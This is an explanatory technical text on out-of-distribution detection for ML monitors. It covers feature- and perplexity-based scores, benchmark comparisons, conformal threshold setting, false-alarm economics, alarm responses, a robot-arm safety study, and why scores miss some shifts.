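Keser and colleagues built their monitor of unanticipated shifts in driving on feature vectors from four large pretrained vision models (CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO). Such features already describe a scene well, so the density model can stay simple. The researchers compared five ways of modeling the distribution of the training images' vectors. The two simplest measured an image's average similarity to all training images and its similarity to their mean, which takes one comparison instead of thousands. The others were a Gaussian mixture, a normalizing flow and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data.

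The main training set was Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes. The tests for semantic shift used Lost and Found, which contains real road hazards, and a set of street scenes with artificially inserted objects. The tests for covariate shift used a mix of real and synthetic images of fog, rain, snow, night and lens flare. Two other datasets, one of them of Indian roads, combined both kinds of shift.

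The AUROC values below compare the best combination, a flow on features from Grounding DINO, with several existing scores. GradNorm measures the size of the network's gradients.

| Score | Real hazards | Inserted objects | Dense fog | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| kNN | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GradNorm | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Flow, features from ImageNet training | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
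| Flow, features from Grounding DINO | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The comparison with the existing scores isn't entirely fair, because they relied on a ResNet-50 trained to label the parts of street scenes, while the best flow used a different and newer type of network. Energy's AUROC of 0.49 in dense fog also suggests that it carried no information in this setup, so the result is weak evidence about how energy would perform in an ordinary classifier. With CLIP's version of ResNet-50, a Gaussian mixture scored 0.90 on real hazards and 0.85 in dense fog, which still beat energy and kNN but fell behind GradNorm in fog.

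The last two rows of the table are more informative because they use the same type of network and density model but different pretraining. For the inserted objects, the flow had an FPR@95 of 53% with ImageNet features, so it accepted about half of the altered scenes, and 2% with Grounding DINO features. Broader pretraining therefore seems to help most with new objects. The density model also matters. On the same Grounding DINO features and inserted objects, FPR@95 was 82% for similarity to the mean and 58% for a Gaussian mixture, compared with 2% for the flow.

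The flow still missed many subtle changes. It accepted 36% of the images with light fog and 35% of those with real rain, which left no visible drops on the lens. It accepted none with synthetic rain, where drops were visible. Filtering out unfamiliar images helped the network that labels street scenes, but it meant discarding most of the images. When Keser and colleagues kept only the most familiar quarter of the Indian scenes, the average overlap between the network's labels and the correct ones rose from 43.6% to 49.4%.

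### Perplexity and token features for text

A language model writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each one. Log-perplexity averages the surprise over an output of L tokens:

s_perp = −(1/L) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log p(y_L | y₁, …, y_(L−1), x)]

Here x is the input and y₁ to y_L are the output tokens. If a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the score is (0.69 + 0.69 + 2.30)/3 = 1.23. The perplexity is e^1.23 ≈ 3.4, as though the model had chosen among 3.4 equally likely tokens at each step. The score takes almost no extra computation where the token probabilities are available, but it can be computed only after the model has generated some output. Like MSP, it assumes that the model is less confident when the input is unfamiliar.

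That assumption can fail when several outputs would be equally good. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, so it tended to rank the unfamiliar articles as slightly more familiar than the BBC's. In an earlier study that the paper cites, models trained on the BBC sometimes summarised CNN articles with the sentence "All images are copyrighted". A model can write such a stock phrase with great confidence, which could explain the low AUROC.

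Distances between features avoid this problem, but a text has one vector for each token. The usual solution is to average the vectors and compute the Mahalanobis distance of the average, but averaging can hide the anomaly. In an example from Hofmann and colleagues, each familiar text has two tokens, with vectors close to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has two tokens with vectors close to (−1, 1) and (1, −1). All the averages are near (0, 0), so no score computed from the average can separate the two groups.

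AP-OOD replaces the average with attention pooling, which gives some tokens more weight than others. For a learned vector w, token z_s receives a weight proportional to exp(β w·z_s), where β controls how unequal the weights are. Suppose w = (1, 1) and β = 1. In a familiar text with two tokens, the products w·z are 2 and −2, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and the weighted sum of the products is 1.93. In an unfamiliar text, both products are 0, so the weighted sum is 0. The method takes the squared difference between this sum and the same quantity computed over the whole training corpus, which is also 1.93 in this example. The result is 0 for the familiar text and about 3.7 for the unfamiliar one.

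The full score adds up these squared differences for many vectors w. Training chooses the vectors so that the differences are small on familiar text, while a penalty stops the vectors from shrinking to zero. If β = 0, all tokens weigh the same, and if there are also as many vectors as features, the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance. The method needs access to the token vectors and a set of familiar texts (100,000 in most of the experiments). It can use OOD examples but doesn't need them. It runs more slowly than the Mahalanobis score but much faster than the language model's own encoder.

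The AUROC values below are averages over four OOD collections for summarisation and eight for English-to-French translation. All four scores use the models' outputs.

| Score | Summarisation | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis, averaged tokens | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| kNN, averaged tokens | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| AP-OOD | 0.96 | 0.77 |

When AP-OOD used the vectors of the input text instead, its AUROC for summarisation rose to 0.99. Its FPR@95 was 4.7%, compared with 27.8% for the best competing method. In translation, even AP-OOD accepted about 70% of the unfamiliar texts at that threshold. Perplexity worked much better in translation than in summarisation. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to low aleatoric uncertainty in translation, where a source sentence has few acceptable translations and high perplexity is therefore more likely to mean that the input is unfamiliar.

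These models were trained for single tasks. For a general assistant, the first difficulty is defining what counts as familiar, because its training data are vast, often secret and collected over several stages. Hofmann and colleagues checked that their method works on Pythia-160M, a small general language model, but left larger models to future work. They also question how well results on particular datasets indicate a general ability to detect unfamiliar text.

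### Why no score wins everywhere

Papers that propose a score usually show it beating its predecessors. In 2021 Tajwar and colleagues checked such claims by training all the networks the same way and testing the scores on 16 pairs of ID and OOD image datasets, without using OOD samples for tuning. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12 pairs and MSP on 14, but no method won on all 16. When they repeated the experiment with a tenth of the training data, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on only three pairs and MSP on seven. They attribute the drop to the amount of data Mahalanobis needs to estimate its covariance matrix.

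They also built two small two-dimensional examples to show that the disagreement does not come from implementation details. In one, the OOD points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier therefore assigns them higher confidence than familiar points, and MSP has an AUROC of 0, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. In the other, the OOD points lie close to the class boundary and to a few stray training points, and MSP has an AUROC of 1, while the distance has an AUROC of only 0.325.

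OpenOOD v1.5 repeated the comparison on a larger scale in 2023 and also found no single winner. The table shows some of its AUROC results for CIFAR-10, the small ten-class dataset, and for ImageNet. "Near" OOD images resemble the training images or are hard to detect, and "far" ones, such as pictures of textures, are easier to detect. ASH prunes and rescales the network's activations before computing the energy.

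| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| kNN | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

ASH was the worst of these scores on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. It also did much worse when Zhang and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with a transformer, whereas relative Mahalanobis did better.

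A second OpenOOD test included blurred, restyled and newly collected photographs of the known classes as familiar inputs. On ImageNet, the near-OOD results of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points, and MSP dropped from 0.76 to 0.61. The benchmark counts this as a failure because the photographs still show known classes, but a developer who wants to detect a faulty camera might want such inputs flagged.

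How well a score works also depends on how the developer trained the classifier. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different techniques. The type of OOD image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of score and training technique accounted for another 21%, more than either the score or the technique alone. Detection improved as the networks' accuracy rose to 76%, the level of the standard network, and then declined slightly. Techniques that raise accuracy further, such as training on blends of two images, can compress the features and make familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more.

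SCALE, a relative of ASH, had the best average rank, but its results varied widely between networks and were best on those trained in the standard way. The Gram score, which compares statistics of the activations across many layers, came second and varied much less. OpenOOD, however, had reported an AUROC of only 0.62 for Gram on near-OOD images for ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues included more distant test images, which may explain part of the difference.

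Outside photographs, a score may do no better than chance. *MOOD* (2026) evaluated detectors for models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, the median AUROC of every detector that used no OOD labels was within 0.01 of chance. The strongest of these, based on the angle between feature vectors, had a mean AUROC of 0.531. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) reports that in recent medical and industrial benchmarks, the performance of many scores also varies substantially outside the settings they were developed for. *SABRE* (2026), a method for selecting detectors, identifies the assumption in question, which is that a detector's benchmark performance is a stable property that will carry over to deployment.

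### What favours each score when the shift is unknown

MSP is a sensible starting point if the developer is mainly worried about wrong answers. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well three of the scores separated misclassified ID images from correctly classified ones. MSP had an AUROC of 0.85, kNN 0.63 and Gram 0.50, which is chance. But MSP is poor at separating difficult familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Its AUROC for detecting OOD images was 0.91 against correctly classified ID images but only 0.68 against misclassified ones. For kNN, the drop was only from 0.89 to 0.84. This weakness matters if the alarm is supposed to show that the environment has changed, but not if a person will check both kinds of image anyway.

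Energy is worth trying wherever the logits are available, since it takes no more computation than MSP. The case for it is clearer when the classifier had standard training than when its training may have disturbed the scale of the logits.

For heavily regularised networks, Krumpl and colleagues recommend kNN, Gram or relative Mahalanobis, because these depend less on the exact size of the activations. Of the three, kNN assumes the least about the shape of the training data and suits classes that contain several distinct groups, if the developer can store the examples. Relative Mahalanobis needs far less memory. The evidence for plain Mahalanobis is weaker, given its result on ImageNet and its need for plentiful data.

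A density model on pretrained features is attractive when the monitored system is closed, or when new objects and new conditions are both possible. It can use the same features for several systems, but a large extra network has to run on every input. Reconstruction error suits fewer settings. It works best where normal inputs vary little, as with a fixed camera above a production line, and unfamiliar inputs are likely to break a regular pattern.

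For language models, feature-based scores have stronger evidence than perplexity in open-ended tasks such as summarisation. Perplexity is easier to defend when only a few outputs would be correct, or when a supplier exposes only token probabilities.

A developer can also combine scores that rely on different assumptions. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that merging several scores, after limiting extreme feature values, outperformed individual post-hoc methods on CIFAR and ImageNet. A simpler option is to run MSP and kNN side by side and raise an alarm if either passes its threshold, so that MSP can catch inputs the model is unsure about and kNN can catch inputs far from the training data. Using both can raise the false alarm rate. If each score flags 1% of harmless inputs, the pair flags between 1% and 2%.

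## Setting the alarm threshold and deciding what an alarm triggers

A dissimilarity score only ranks inputs. To turn it into a monitor, a developer has to choose a threshold, usually without examples of the shifts to come, and decide what the system does when an input's score exceeds the threshold. With only familiar data, the developer can control false alarms on familiar inputs but can't find out how many failures the monitor will catch.

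### A threshold from familiar data

The developer computes scores for a calibration set of harmless in-distribution inputs that were not used to train the classifier or fit the score. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that 1% of this set exceeds.

A conformal p-value makes the same comparison for a single input x and corrects for the size of the calibration set. With n calibration scores,

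p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1)

If n is 999 and four calibration scores are higher than the new input's score, p = 5/1000 = 0.005. A monitor with a target rate of 1% flags every input with p ≤ 0.01, so it flags this one. In effect, the threshold is the tenth-highest calibration score.

The target rate holds because the score of a new input from the same distribution as the other 999 is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the joint ranking, so it lands in the top ten 1% of the time. Ties can only make alarms rarer. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) explain in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that the inputs must be exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information. Measurements taken over time often violate this condition. The score can be any function that stays fixed across the calibration data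 and the new inputs.

The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, but a developer usually has only one. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) give the distribution of the actual rate for continuous scores. With a target of 1% and 999 calibration scores, the actual rate is between about 0.5% and 1.6% for 90% of calibration sets. With 9,999 scores, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. They also propose a correction that raises the p-values enough for the guarantee to hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 scores, this raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the monitor raises fewer alarms and misses more out-of-distribution inputs.

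A small calibration set also limits how low the target false-alarm rate can be. With n calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a monitor with a target rate of 0.01% needs at least 9,999 scores and would never raise an alarm with 999.

The guarantee doesn't cover recall. A random score would satisfy it, but would flag only 1% of harmful inputs, the same rate as for harmless ones. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) reports that on the OpenOOD benchmark, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, thresholds set this way to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted between 32% and 91% of OOD images. Recall was therefore between 9% and 68% at a false positive rate of 5%, and allowing fewer false positives would have lowered it further.

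### What a 1% false positive rate means in practice

The rarer the failures, the harder it is to act on the alarms, because a larger share of them are false. Suppose a system receives one million inputs a day, 100 of them harmful and unfamiliar, and its monitor has a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 40%. The monitor would catch 40 harmful inputs a day and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, would be about 0.4%.

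Now let 2% of the inputs be benign novelty, which the monitor flags 90% of the time.

| Type of input | Inputs per day | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and unfamiliar | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Benign novelty | 20,000 | 90% | 18,000 |
| Other harmless inputs | 979,900 | 1% | 9,799 |

False alarms rise to about 27,800 and precision falls to 0.14%. The false positive rate is still 1% because it counts only harmless inputs from the training distribution. A developer who calibrates on those inputs alone won't anticipate the extra 18,000 alarms. For language models, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) measures false alarms on harmless inputs from outside the training distribution, using harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili.

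If each alarm takes a person two minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 930 hours a day, the work of 116 people on eight-hour shifts. By the cost condition given earlier, reviewing every alarm is worthwhile only if preventing one failure is worth about 700 reviews. Without the benign novelty, the figure would be 250. Hennhöfer and colleagues also warn of alert fatigue, in which frequent false alarms erode people's trust in the system.

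A stricter threshold mainly reduces false alarms on ordinary inputs. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, there would be only about 98 of these, but if the monitor still flagged half of the benign novel inputs, those would produce another 10,000 alarms. The stricter threshold would probably also lower recall.

A developer can instead set a target for the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, works on a batch of m inputs:

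1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, where α is the tolerated share of false alarms.
3. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

Bates and colleagues proved that this controls the false discovery rate even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. Hennhöfer and colleagues give an example with 1,000 calibration points and a target false discovery rate of 20%, in which 18% of the alarms were false and the detector found 99% of the anomalies.

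The procedure needs much more calibration data when failures are rare. To flag 40 inputs out of a million with α = 10%, the fortieth p-value must be at most 0.000004, which requires about 250,000 calibration scores. The guarantee is again an average, and *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that most existing methods control only this average, so the share of false alarms in a particular batch can be higher. The procedure also treats an alarm as correct if the input did not come from the calibration distribution, so a list that meets the 10% target could still consist mostly of harmless novel inputs.

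### Repeated tests and stale thresholds

False alarms also add up when a monitor tests the same system repeatedly. With a 1% false alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39% over 50 independent tests and 99% over 500. Successive camera frames aren't independent, so false alarms tend to come in runs. Requiring three alarms in a row filters out isolated glitches, but it delays the response and doesn't prevent false alarms caused by a harmless but unusual object that stays in view.

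The p-values are also dependent, because they are all computed from the same calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that if the calibration scores happen to be low, the p-values of all later inputs tend to be too small. This can cause extra false alarms in a batch test that combines many p-values as though they were independent. Bates and colleagues calculated that one such test, designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time, would do so 20.5% of the time with three new inputs for every calibration input. They also derived a corrected version. For a continuous stream, conformal martingales accumulate evidence of a change over time.

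A threshold becomes outdated when the harmless inputs change. Suppose their scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a false positive rate of 1%. A new camera that raises every score by half a standard deviation would increase the rate to 3.4%, and one that lowers every score by the same amount would reduce it to 0.2%. The drop is easier to overlook because the only sign is fewer alarms, yet the monitor may be missing more failures. Retraining the classifier can have either effect even if the inputs stay the same, since it changes the features or logits used to compute the score.

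The usual remedy is to collect a new calibration set. If only the mix of inputs has changed, the developer can reweight the old set instead. For example, if night scenes made up 10% of the calibration data but are 50% of current inputs, each night score gets a weight of 5 and each day score a weight of 5/9. Hennhöfer and colleagues caution that this works only where the old and new data overlap. Reweighting can't make up for a calibration set with no night scenes, and if the set had only a few, the threshold would depend on a handful of scores.

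### Choosing a response

The response to an alarm should depend on how much a false alarm costs and how quickly the system has to act.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Log the input | Storage | No protection until somebody reads the log |
| Send it to a person | The reviewer's time | Minutes to days, while the output waits |
| Abstain | The user gets no answer | None |
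| Hand over to a simpler controller | Slower or less capable operation | The time needed to switch |
| Stop | Loss of service, and sometimes a new danger | The time needed to reach a safe state |

Logging takes few resources, so a developer can use a loose threshold for it. Responses that take more resources need higher precision, so the developer can set two thresholds, logging inputs with p ≤ 0.01 and sending those with p ≤ 0.0001 to a person. Of a million familiar inputs, the system would log about 10,000 and send about 100 for review. This assumes that alarms with lower p-values are more often correct, which the developer can check in the log.

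Human review works for a chest X-ray that can wait an hour, but less well for a moving vehicle. *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (Paudel, 2022) describes a robot that recorded how well it had detected pedestrians at each location. When it returned to a place, it either drove itself or let a person take over, depending on the penalties assigned to each combination of decision and outcome. Paudel objects that human takeover may be undesirable or impractical in many applications. Stopping isn't always safe either, since a car that halts in a motorway lane creates a hazard.

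Hodge and colleagues also recommend planning what happens after the immediate action. Their update strategy specifies how to assess an alert's impact and how to correct its cause. Without such a plan, the system may abstain on the same type of input for months.

### A test of safety on a robot arm

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) examined whether OOD detection makes a system safer. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target. In the training environment, the arm succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts and never caused a dangerous drop, meaning one onto the floor or from more than 10 cm above the table.

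They then made five changes, one at a time, and ran 100 attempts with each. They also built three monitors. One measured the distance from the current state to the nearest training states, and two measured how badly a model predicted what would happen next. They set each monitor's threshold to accept 99% of held-out familiar data.

The monitors did well on AUROC, the usual measure, averaging 0.89 to 0.90 for recognising the changed environments. But an alarm helps only if it leaves enough time to act. The fallback was to freeze the arm, so Haider and colleagues replayed each attempt that ended in a dangerous drop and looked for the last moment at which freezing would have prevented it. On average, that moment was 10 to 20 time steps before the drop, depending on how the environment had changed.

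The results below are for the monitor with the best average recall, which predicts one step ahead.

| Change | AUROC | Dangerous drops | Preventable by freezing | Drops flagged in time | Other attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 0.99 | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 0.78 | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of box | 0.98 | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
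| Box near the table's edge | 0.77 | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 0.98 | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

The moving box shows that a high AUROC can indicate little about safety. The monitor detected the change almost perfectly but gave timely warning of only 29% of the drops. Much of the shortfall came from the fallback, since freezing the arm could prevent only 27 of the 68 drops. With the heavy box, the problem was that the monitor received only positions and movements, so it could not detect the extra weight until the arm began to interact with the box.

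At these rates, the monitor gave timely warning of about 122 of the 198 drops and raised an alarm in about 227 of the 302 attempts without a drop. Freezing the arm at every alarm would probably have prevented many drops, but the arm would have finished few of its tasks. Preventing drops isn't enough to show that the monitor is useful, because freezing the arm at the start of every attempt would also prevent many of them. The study evaluated alarms on recorded attempts and never let a monitor control the arm, so it supports only a potential safety benefit, with many tasks left unfinished. Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is a useful part of a safety case but "overly sensitive but not very specific", because it doesn't distinguish dangerous unfamiliar situations from harmless ones.

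### Updating the reference data

If reviewing an alarm shows that a novel input is harmless, the developer can add it to the reference data, the familiar examples used to compute the score. With a kNN score, the developer stores the input's feature vector, and similar inputs then score lower. If most of the 18,000 daily alarms from benign novelty came from one newly popular type of request, adding a modest number of examples confirmed as harmless could prevent many of those alarms.

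The threshold then needs recalibrating on examples that are not stored as kNN references. A stored example has a distance of zero to itself, so reusing it for calibration would make scores for harmless inputs look lower than they are and set the threshold too low.

Adding only reviewed false alarms to the calibration set causes the opposite problem. Suppose the developer adds 50 of them to the original 999 scores. About 59 of the 1,049 scores, or 5.6%, are now above the old threshold, although only 1% of harmless inputs score that high. The new threshold is again the tenth-highest score, but its actual false positive rate is about 0.17%, so the monitor is much less sensitive than intended.

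To avoid this bias, people also have to review some inputs that raised no alarm. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) describes a system in which experts label every flagged input and a random sample of the rest. If the sample is one in five, each OOD input found in it counts five times. The system aims to keep the share of OOD inputs that the monitor accepts below a limit such as 5%. At first every input goes to an expert, and the system relaxes the threshold only once there are enough labels to be confident of meeting the limit.

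Yamada and colleagues' method also retrains the score on the OOD inputs that experts find. In tests that began with the energy score, this raised the acceptance rate for familiar inputs by more than 40% compared with adjusting the threshold alone, while keeping to the 5% limit. When the OOD images changed to a type that was harder to recognise, the monitor temporarily accepted too many of them. In one such test, the retrained score at first did worse than the fixed one because retraining had fitted it to the earlier type.

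In these experiments 20% of the images were OOD, but when failures are rare, random checks find very few of them. In the hypothetical system above, 60 harmful inputs a day raise no alarm. If people checked one in a thousand of the unflagged inputs, they would review nearly 1,000 a day and find a harmful one about every 17 days. Such checks can show whether the false positive rate has drifted, but they take a long time to reveal poor recall.

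Reviewers will sometimes approve harmful inputs by mistake. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) studies calibration sets that contain a few unnoticed outliers. As long as these outliers tend to have high scores, the false positive rate stays below its target, but the monitor detects fewer outliers. For example, if the 20 highest of 999 calibration scores belong to harmful inputs of one kind, a monitor with its threshold at the tenth-highest score will miss about half of the new inputs of that kind.

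Deleting all the highest calibration scores is a poor solution, because some belong to harmless inputs. If a developer removes the ten highest scores from a clean set of 999 and recalibrates for a false alarm rate of 1%, the actual rate becomes about 1.9%. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person label a limited number of the highest-scoring calibration examples, for instance 50, and remove only the confirmed outliers. In their experiments, this improved detection while keeping the false alarm rate approximately under control.

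Mistakes in the reference data can do more damage, because they change the scores. With a kNN score and a small k, a few harmful inputs stored as familiar are enough to hide others like them. An attacker could exploit this by submitting inputs that each look harmless but move gradually towards a harmful kind. Before adopting an update, the developer can rescore known failures to see whether any have fallen below the threshold. The developer can also keep the previous reference set in case the update has to be undone.

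## Which shifts and failures the scores miss

Some unfamiliar inputs get the same scores as familiar ones, so no threshold can separate them. The theoretical limit described earlier guarantees that such inputs exist for every score, but doesn't show whether ordinary shifts produce them. Much of the evidence that they do comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues. They argue that a feature distance measures whether an input produces unusual features, while an output score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose. Detectors make mistakes because an input can meet either condition without coming from a different distribution, and can come from a different distribution without meeting either condition.

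### Differences the network never learned

A classifier learns features that help it tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It correctly classified 95% of new images from those classes. They then tested it on dogs. Fur and legs may be enough to separate a cat from an airplane or a truck, so the network could do well in training without learning what separates a cat from a dog. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

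Training on only three classes is an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also measured the overlap in four networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They took OOD images from three collections: ImageNet-OOD (new classes that don't overlap with ImageNet's), Textures, and iNaturalist (photographs of living things). For each collection, they trained a linear classifier on labelled features from both the familiar and the OOD images. This "oracle" uses information that no real monitor would have, yet it still confused some images in the harder collections. Li and colleagues treat its remaining error as a minimum for every feature-based score. This slightly overstates the result, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a curved one might separate more images.

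When training data is narrow, the scores can miss much larger differences. A chest X-ray classifier is trained only on chest images, so features that distinguish chests from knees don't help it recognise pneumonia, and the network may discard them. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) examines this effect in classifiers trained on a single domain (one kind of image). A ResNet that started from pretrained weights still had an FPR@95 of 38.9% on inputs from other domains and 61.8% on new classes within the domain.

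Developers also design classifiers to ignore some changes, such as changes in where an object appears in the picture. Li and colleagues point out that this makes covariate shift harder to detect from the classifier's outputs, since a change the classifier ignores leaves its outputs the same. Missing such a shift does no harm if the outputs are still correct.

### Useful features lost among irrelevant ones

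Even when a network has learned a feature that reveals the shift, variation in its other features can hide the shift. Suppose the features are independent, each has a standard deviation of 1, and the shift raises one of them by 3. A Mahalanobis distance computed from that feature alone has an AUROC of 0.97. Adding 99 unaffected features lowers the AUROC to about 0.67, because random variation in those 99 puts many familiar inputs as far from the mean as the shifted ones.

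Li and colleagues measured this loss in the same four ImageNet networks. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the familiar and OOD features together and kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. Mahalanobis improved by more than ten percentage points on average. For the two transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis and the oracle.

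A developer cannot choose the directions this way without OOD images, and the best choice for detecting one collection can worsen detection of another. In one transformer, the 32 directions selected with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that collection but significantly worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis, which tries to discount irrelevant features using only familiar data, gave the transformers little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD.

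### Doubt about the label

Output scores rest on the assumption that confidence indicates familiarity, which can fail in both directions. Classifiers can be unsure about familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, but the dataset gives each photograph only one label. Li and colleagues used human annotations of how many labels apply to each photograph and found that classifiers were much less certain about photographs to which several labels applied. Output scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The photographs come from the training distribution, so flagging them produces false alarms, and raising the threshold to accept them lets more OOD images through.

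Classifiers can also be confident about unfamiliar inputs. A small network trained to tell automobiles from trucks labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks. ImageNet classifiers' confidence on striped patterns from the Textures dataset was indistinguishable from that on familiar images, and every output score performed close to chance.

Li and colleagues then tested 14 networks on the three OOD collections with four output scores: MSP, the largest logit, energy and entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. Each score had an average FPR@95 above 60%.

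Results varied widely between networks. With the energy score, a ResNet-50 accepted 78% of ImageNet-OOD and 59% of Textures. The largest network, a transformer pretrained on internet-scale data with DINOv2, accepted 47% and 39%.

The results for text look worse but are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues used BART, a language model trained on MultiNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It judged 96% of familiar pairs correctly. At the usual threshold, a monitor using its output scores accepted about 95% of pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, and more than 80% of pairs from QNLI, a dataset based on questions about Wikipedia. But SNLI uses the same three labels as MultiNLI, so the model may judge many of its pairs correctly. Those pairs would be benign novelty, which a monitor meant to catch wrong answers should accept.

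### Why a better density model can detect worse

Density models don't depend on class labels, but they have a different problem, which Li and colleagues illustrate with numbers on a line. Familiar inputs come from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs come from N(2, 1). The density model is N(μ, 1), so its score increases with an input's distance from μ.

Setting μ = 0 matches the training distribution exactly and gives an AUROC of 0.86, but the model ranks a familiar input at −1.5 as less familiar than an OOD input at 1. Setting μ = −1 fits the training data worse but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because low values mostly come from familiar inputs and the model no longer ranks them as unfamiliar. Lowering μ further brings the ranking closer to a ranking by x itself, which is the best possible for this shift.

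That improvement depends on the direction of the shift. If the OOD inputs came from N(−2, 1) instead, the exact model would still have an AUROC of 0.86, but the model with μ = −1 would perform at chance. The best test depends on the ratio q(x)/p(x), which p(x) alone does not determine.

The density also depends on how the developer records the input. Suppose an image's brightness x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so dark images are the least familiar. If the developer records x² instead, the values are evenly spread and all images look equally familiar. Recording x⁴ makes the dark images the most familiar. The images and the ratio q/p are the same in all three cases.

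A good density model may capture differences that don't matter to the developer. Suppose half the training images show cats, divided equally among 10 breeds, and half show dogs, divided equally among 1,000 breeds. A model that captures the frequency of each breed gives every dog breed a probability 100 times lower than every cat breed. This makes familiar dogs look suspicious even when the aim is to detect other animals.

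Some researchers test for typicality instead of density, asking whether an input lies in a region that contains most of the probability. With 10,000 independent standard normal coordinates, nearly all points lie about 100 units from the origin, even though the density is highest at the origin. A test based on distance from the origin would flag a point at the origin, but a test based on the average coordinate would accept it, because that average is close to zero for ordinary points too. The developer again has to guess which property the shift will change.

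Li and colleagues observed the conflict between fit and detection in real models. They fitted one Gaussian per ImageNet class to a ResNet-50's features, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with an identity matrix, which treats the features as uncorrelated and equally variable. The fit worsened at each step, while detection of ImageNet-OOD improved. Among normalizing flows trained on celebrity photographs, the worst-fitting models detected CIFAR-10 images poorly, but beyond a certain point detection declined as fit improved.

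They also tested an ImageNet-trained diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. Its loss detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. When they added noise to texture images, the model often rebuilt them accurately despite never having trained on them, contrary to the assumption behind reconstruction error.

### Attempts to repair the scores

Another remedy Li and colleagues tested was adding a normalized MSP score to a normalized Mahalanobis score. This improved detection of Textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, an established method that combines features and logits, didn't consistently beat the separate scores either. Combining scores helps only where they fail on different inputs. If a network produces the same features for dogs and cats, it also produces the same logits, because it computes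 the logits from the features.

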